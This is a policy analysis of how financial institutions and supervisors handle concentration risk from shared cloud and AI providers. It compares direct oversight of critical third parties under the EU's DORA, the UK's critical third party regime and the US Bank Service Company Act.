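An institution can protect itself against the failure of one AI model by keeping a second one ready. How much this helps depends on where the two models run. Suppose a bank's cloud fails in 1% of years and each model independently fails in 2%. With one model, the bank loses its AI service in about 3% of years. A second model on the same cloud cuts that to just over 1%. A third makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the cloud.

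An institution can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. A bank can download a copy, decide when to update it, and keep using it even if the developer closes down or changes its terms. The Financial Stability Board thinks these models could reduce lock-in, and it notes that small language models need far less computing power than large ones, which makes them easier to run on the bank's own premises. If the bank runs its copy on a rented cloud, though, a cloud outage will still stop the model.

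Moving the model in-house removes the dependence on the cloud, but it also moves the bank back towards the left-hand column of the table, where it has more outages of its own and shares fewer with others. That may be good for the financial system but not worth it for the bank, which has to pay for the extra machines and staff. It also does not prevent herding, because ten banks with private copies of the same open-weight model may still turn down the same borrowers.

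Using two clouds addresses the problem more directly. Grab, the Southeast Asian company in the 2022 paper, used both Amazon's and Microsoft's. But operators warned CPMI-IOSCO that each additional provider adds costs, administrative work and risks of its own. A second cloud helps only if the bank has tested its important services there and can move them in time.

All ten banks in the example could follow this advice and choose the same second cloud provider without knowing it, because none can see the others' contracts. CPMI-IOSCO report that some authorities therefore collect data on which providers payment and settlement operators use, but a supervisor's data may cover only its own sector or country.

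## Supervising the providers directly

A supervisor that finds too many banks relying on one provider usually has authority over the banks but not the provider. Most countries rely on indirect oversight, in which the supervisor makes each institution responsible for managing the risks from its providers. Direct oversight gives a public authority powers over the provider itself.

### One outage under each approach

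Suppose a provider hosts a fraud-detection model for 30 banks, and a faulty update stops the model. Under indirect oversight, each bank tells its supervisor that its fraud checks have failed. The provider's engineers know the cause, but the banks learn only what their contracts entitle them to. The supervisor can order a bank to arrange a backup, but it can't order the provider to test its updates better. Each bank can ask for better testing, though a single customer may have little influence over a large technology company. Crisanto and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that some insurers have pointed out that these providers have significant market power.

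The supervisor may work out from 30 separate reports that there was only one failure. If some of the provider's customers are insurers or foreign banks, their reports go to other authorities, so it may take longer for anyone to see the full effect.

With direct powers, an authority can ask the provider what went wrong and which institutions have lost the service, though this doesn't restore the service any faster. Afterwards it can examine how the provider releases updates and, as far as the law allows, press it to send each one to a few customers first. The authority still needs information from the banks, because a provider may know who its customers are but not which of them could do the work by hand.

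### The proposals of 2022 and 2024

In 2022, Crisanto and colleagues worried about big tech groups that sold financial services as well as technology. A bank supervisor would oversee a group's bank and an insurance supervisor its insurer, but no financial authority oversaw the parent company. Companies in the same group often shared payment systems, customer data and credit scoring, so trouble in one could spread to the others.

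They proposed that the parent company's home authority set group-wide requirements, including on operational resilience, and that authorities elsewhere set requirements for the group's companies in their own countries. They cited China's rules for financial holding companies as an existing example of regulating the company rather than each separate activity.

Legislation takes years, so they also suggested interim steps for supervisors. Supervisors could check whether the institutions they already oversaw would withstand an outage. They could also map how institutions connect through the global big techs, possibly as part of an industry-wide test of business continuity plans. Finally, they could use any direct powers the law already gave them over critical providers.

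In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues began their argument with two observations: AI and cloud providers overlap, and institutions are moving core work to the cloud. For the second, they cite Koh and Prenio (2023), a paper from the same institute. Supervisors expect each institution to verify that its provider is at least as resilient as the authorities require, but the institution may not be able to see all of the provider's controls. Even if every institution checked its provider perfectly, the checks might not address the effects of one provider failing many customers at once, a point for which they cite another paper from the institute, Prenio and Restoy (2022).

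Better registers could solve part of this problem without any new power over providers. If every bank reported its providers and what it used them for, a supervisor could see the banks' joint exposure. It would still need direct powers to do much about the provider.

Crisanto and colleagues are cautious in recommending direct oversight. They write that shared cloud and AI providers strengthen the argument for it "depending on available legal authority", and that "some jurisdictions" may find the case increasingly clear. They don't recommend a single regime or list the powers an authority should have.

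In the July 2022 paper, direct oversight was a stopgap for the few authorities that already had the powers, and the long-term goal was to regulate whole big tech groups. In the next paper, published in December 2024, direct oversight was one of the main policy conclusions, and it concerned the services a provider sells to financial institutions rather than everything its group does. The EU's scheme was only a proposal in July 2022. By December 2024, the EU and the United Kingdom had both passed laws, and their detailed rules were weeks from taking effect.

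### The European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets resilience rules for financial institutions and puts their critical technology providers under EU-level oversight. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, decide which providers are critical.

To designate critical technology providers, the three European Supervisory Authorities start with registers in which institutions must list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Few of the authorities in the 2018 cloud study had similar registers. The three European authorities then work with national supervisors to assess each candidate. They consider how badly a large failure would affect financial services, how important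 the provider's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A provisionally selected provider can argue against its selection before the authorities decide.

The authorities published their first list, of 19 providers, on 18 November 2025. It includes the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, along with IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, and telecoms companies such as Orange. Each provider has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. Oversight includes annual risk analyses, regular reporting and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

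The lead authority has more power to inspect providers than to make them fix what it finds. If a provider refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. When the authority finds a weakness, it can only recommend a remedy. The provider then has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the authority can make a refusal public.

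As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial institutions to suspend or end their use of the service. This would be hard to carry out, because ordering hundreds of banks to stop using a cloud service quickly could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Crisanto and colleagues noted in 2022, citing Dutch central bank researchers, that the proposed law offered few enforcement tools and that its recommendations would not bind providers. The final law added pressure but kept the same basic design.

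### The United Kingdom

In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). In 2023 Parliament created powers to oversee critical third parties, which are providers whose failure could disrupt the financial system as well as a single customer.

The Treasury chooses which providers to designate, generally after a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA. It may designate a provider only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how many financial firms use the services, what type of firms they are, and how much the services matter to essential activities. Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act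 2000 defines an activity as essential if the British economy, or financial stability or confidence, depends on it. The provider can make its case during the process, which takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's first four designations came into force. These covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. The government expects the total, now nine, to stay small.

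A designated provider must manage the risks to its critical services and tell regulators and customers promptly about major incidents. The Bank of England (2024) rules also require it to test how it would cope with severe scenarios, rehearse its response to an incident and assess its own compliance. They cover how it manages changes to its systems, such as the faulty update in the fraud-detection example.

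British regulators can go further than their EU counterparts. They can make binding rules for designated providers and direct a provider to do something or stop doing it. If a provider breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban the services it sells to financial firms. As in the EU, banning a major cloud provider would hurt its customers, so the power to give directions will probably matter more in practice.

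According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services a provider supplies to the financial sector.

### The United States

American bank regulators have had direct powers for much longer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as though the bank performed them itself. If a company processes a bank's payments, for example, examiners can inspect that work at the company. In 2022, Crisanto and colleagues mentioned these powers as one of the existing tools that authorities could use to improve providers' risk management.

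The American powers depend on the service a company provides and require no public designation. Examiners can therefore look at a small company that would never qualify as critical under the British law, without first proving that its failure would threaten the financial system. But the Act is about services to banks, and it doesn't give the agencies a general power over providers to insurers, which the states supervise. Unlike DORA and the British law, it also doesn't require anyone to choose the few providers that matter most to the whole system.

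### AI developers and the lists

Neither the EU's 2025 list nor the nine British designations include a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the authorities designated their cloud and technology businesses.

Earlier in 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended using the new powers to designate AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). So far the Treasury has followed this recommendation only for cloud providers.

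A bank can buy the same AI model through a designated cloud company or directly from its developer. If the bank buys through the cloud company, regulators may be able to examine how reliably that company delivers the model, if they count this as one of its systemic services. If the bank buys from the developer, regulators have no such powers over the developer, although they may oversee the cloud it rents. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that authorities could examine companies further down the supply chain through designated providers' subcontracting procedures. That would help them examine a developer that supplies its model through a designated cloud company, but not one that sells directly to banks.

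The omission may be right for now. Under either law, market share alone isn't enough to designate an AI developer. British firms also still rate few of their AI systems as highly material. If most banks can manage for a few days without a particular model, its developer probably doesn't meet the British test. That could change quickly if many banks start using the same model for fraud detection or payments.

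Designating a developer would also solve only part of the problem with bought AI. British oversight is limited to the resilience of the services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A regulator could press the developer to keep a credit-scoring model running and manage updates carefully. But that wouldn't get the self-employed decorator an explanation for why the bank refused the loan, or stop ten banks from making the same mistake with the same working model.

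### Objections to direct oversight

Direct oversight does not reduce concentration. In the example of ten banks that share a provider, if supervision halved the yearly chance of a serious outage from 1% to 0.5%, all ten banks would still go down together once in 200 years on average. That is about 80 times as likely as five or more of ten separate systems failing in the same year. Supervision could also entrench large providers, if customers take it as a reason to choose them or if smaller rivals struggle with the cost of compliance.

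In November 2026, the British trade association techUK launched a paper on how more competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud computing could support financial services, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues would presumably welcome this, since in 2022 they called for closer cooperation between financial and competition authorities. Competition works more slowly than direct supervision, because new competitors to Amazon's cloud will take years to appear, if they appear at all. Halving the number of outages in the meantime would be worthwhile.

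Supervising providers directly would not prevent most technology failures. Third parties caused only a third of those recorded in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Most of the rest presumably originated within the institutions themselves. But a count of failures gives little indication of how many institutions each one affected, and the case for direct supervision rests on the few failures that affect many.

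Designation may also look like an official guarantee. A bank's purchasing committee could decide that the bank needn't monitor Amazon's cloud because the Bank of England already does. The British authorities anticipated this. The FCA states that designation is not the same as authorisation, and the rules forbid providers from implying that regulators have endorsed them. In *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, Thomas warns that commentary will miss that regulated firms keep all their existing obligations.

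These rules address the legal concern better than the practical one. Designating a provider as critical signals that its collapse would threaten the financial system, so customers may conclude that the government would never let it collapse. They might have assumed this about the largest cloud providers anyway, so the effect could be stronger for a smaller company that few people had previously thought of as critical.

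Most of the largest providers are American, and foreign authorities may struggle to reach them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubt how much control EU regulators will have, even though DORA's list of providers includes some EU subsidiaries. The subsidiary that signs the contracts may not be the part of the group that designs the systems. DORA partly addresses this by barring financial institutions from using a listed provider from outside the EU if it doesn't set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. EU inspectors can also visit premises abroad, but only if the provider consents and the local authority doesn't object.

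The British designations include two American entities, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., so a provider does not need a British company to come under the regime. Enforcing an order against such a provider would be harder if it refused to cooperate. Both regimes probably depend on these companies wanting to keep their European customers. The 2022 proposal would have addressed this by giving the parent company's home authority responsibilities for the whole group, but for Amazon or Microsoft that requires the United States to act.

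A provider can also face conflicting demands. The EU and the United Kingdom have both designated the same Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies, as well as Bloomberg. One authority might want a security flaw fixed within days while another insists on longer testing first. Wraight reports that Constantin Cotzias, Bloomberg's European director, responded to the British designation by saying that "a coherent global approach will be key". The British regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding to coordinate oversight and share information. That should reduce duplicate requests, but it can't settle a conflict between two laws, and such conflicts become more likely as more countries introduce their own regimes.

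Even with the right powers, supervisors may lack the expertise to use them. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and called it imperative for authorities to train, hire and keep people who understand AI. PayTechLaw puts the European Supervisory Authorities' staff for the new oversight at about 30, or fewer than two for each listed provider. National supervisors also contribute people to the joint inspection teams, so the total is higher, but a large cloud provider will still have far more engineers than its overseers do.

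Supervisors can oversee a provider without having as many engineers as it does. They can ask to see its test results, check whether it fixed the faults it found, and compare its account of an outage with what its customers reported. British regulators can also commission a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. They are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Examining an AI developer would require rarer skills than examining a data centre, and supervisors would have to compete with the companies they oversee for people who have them.
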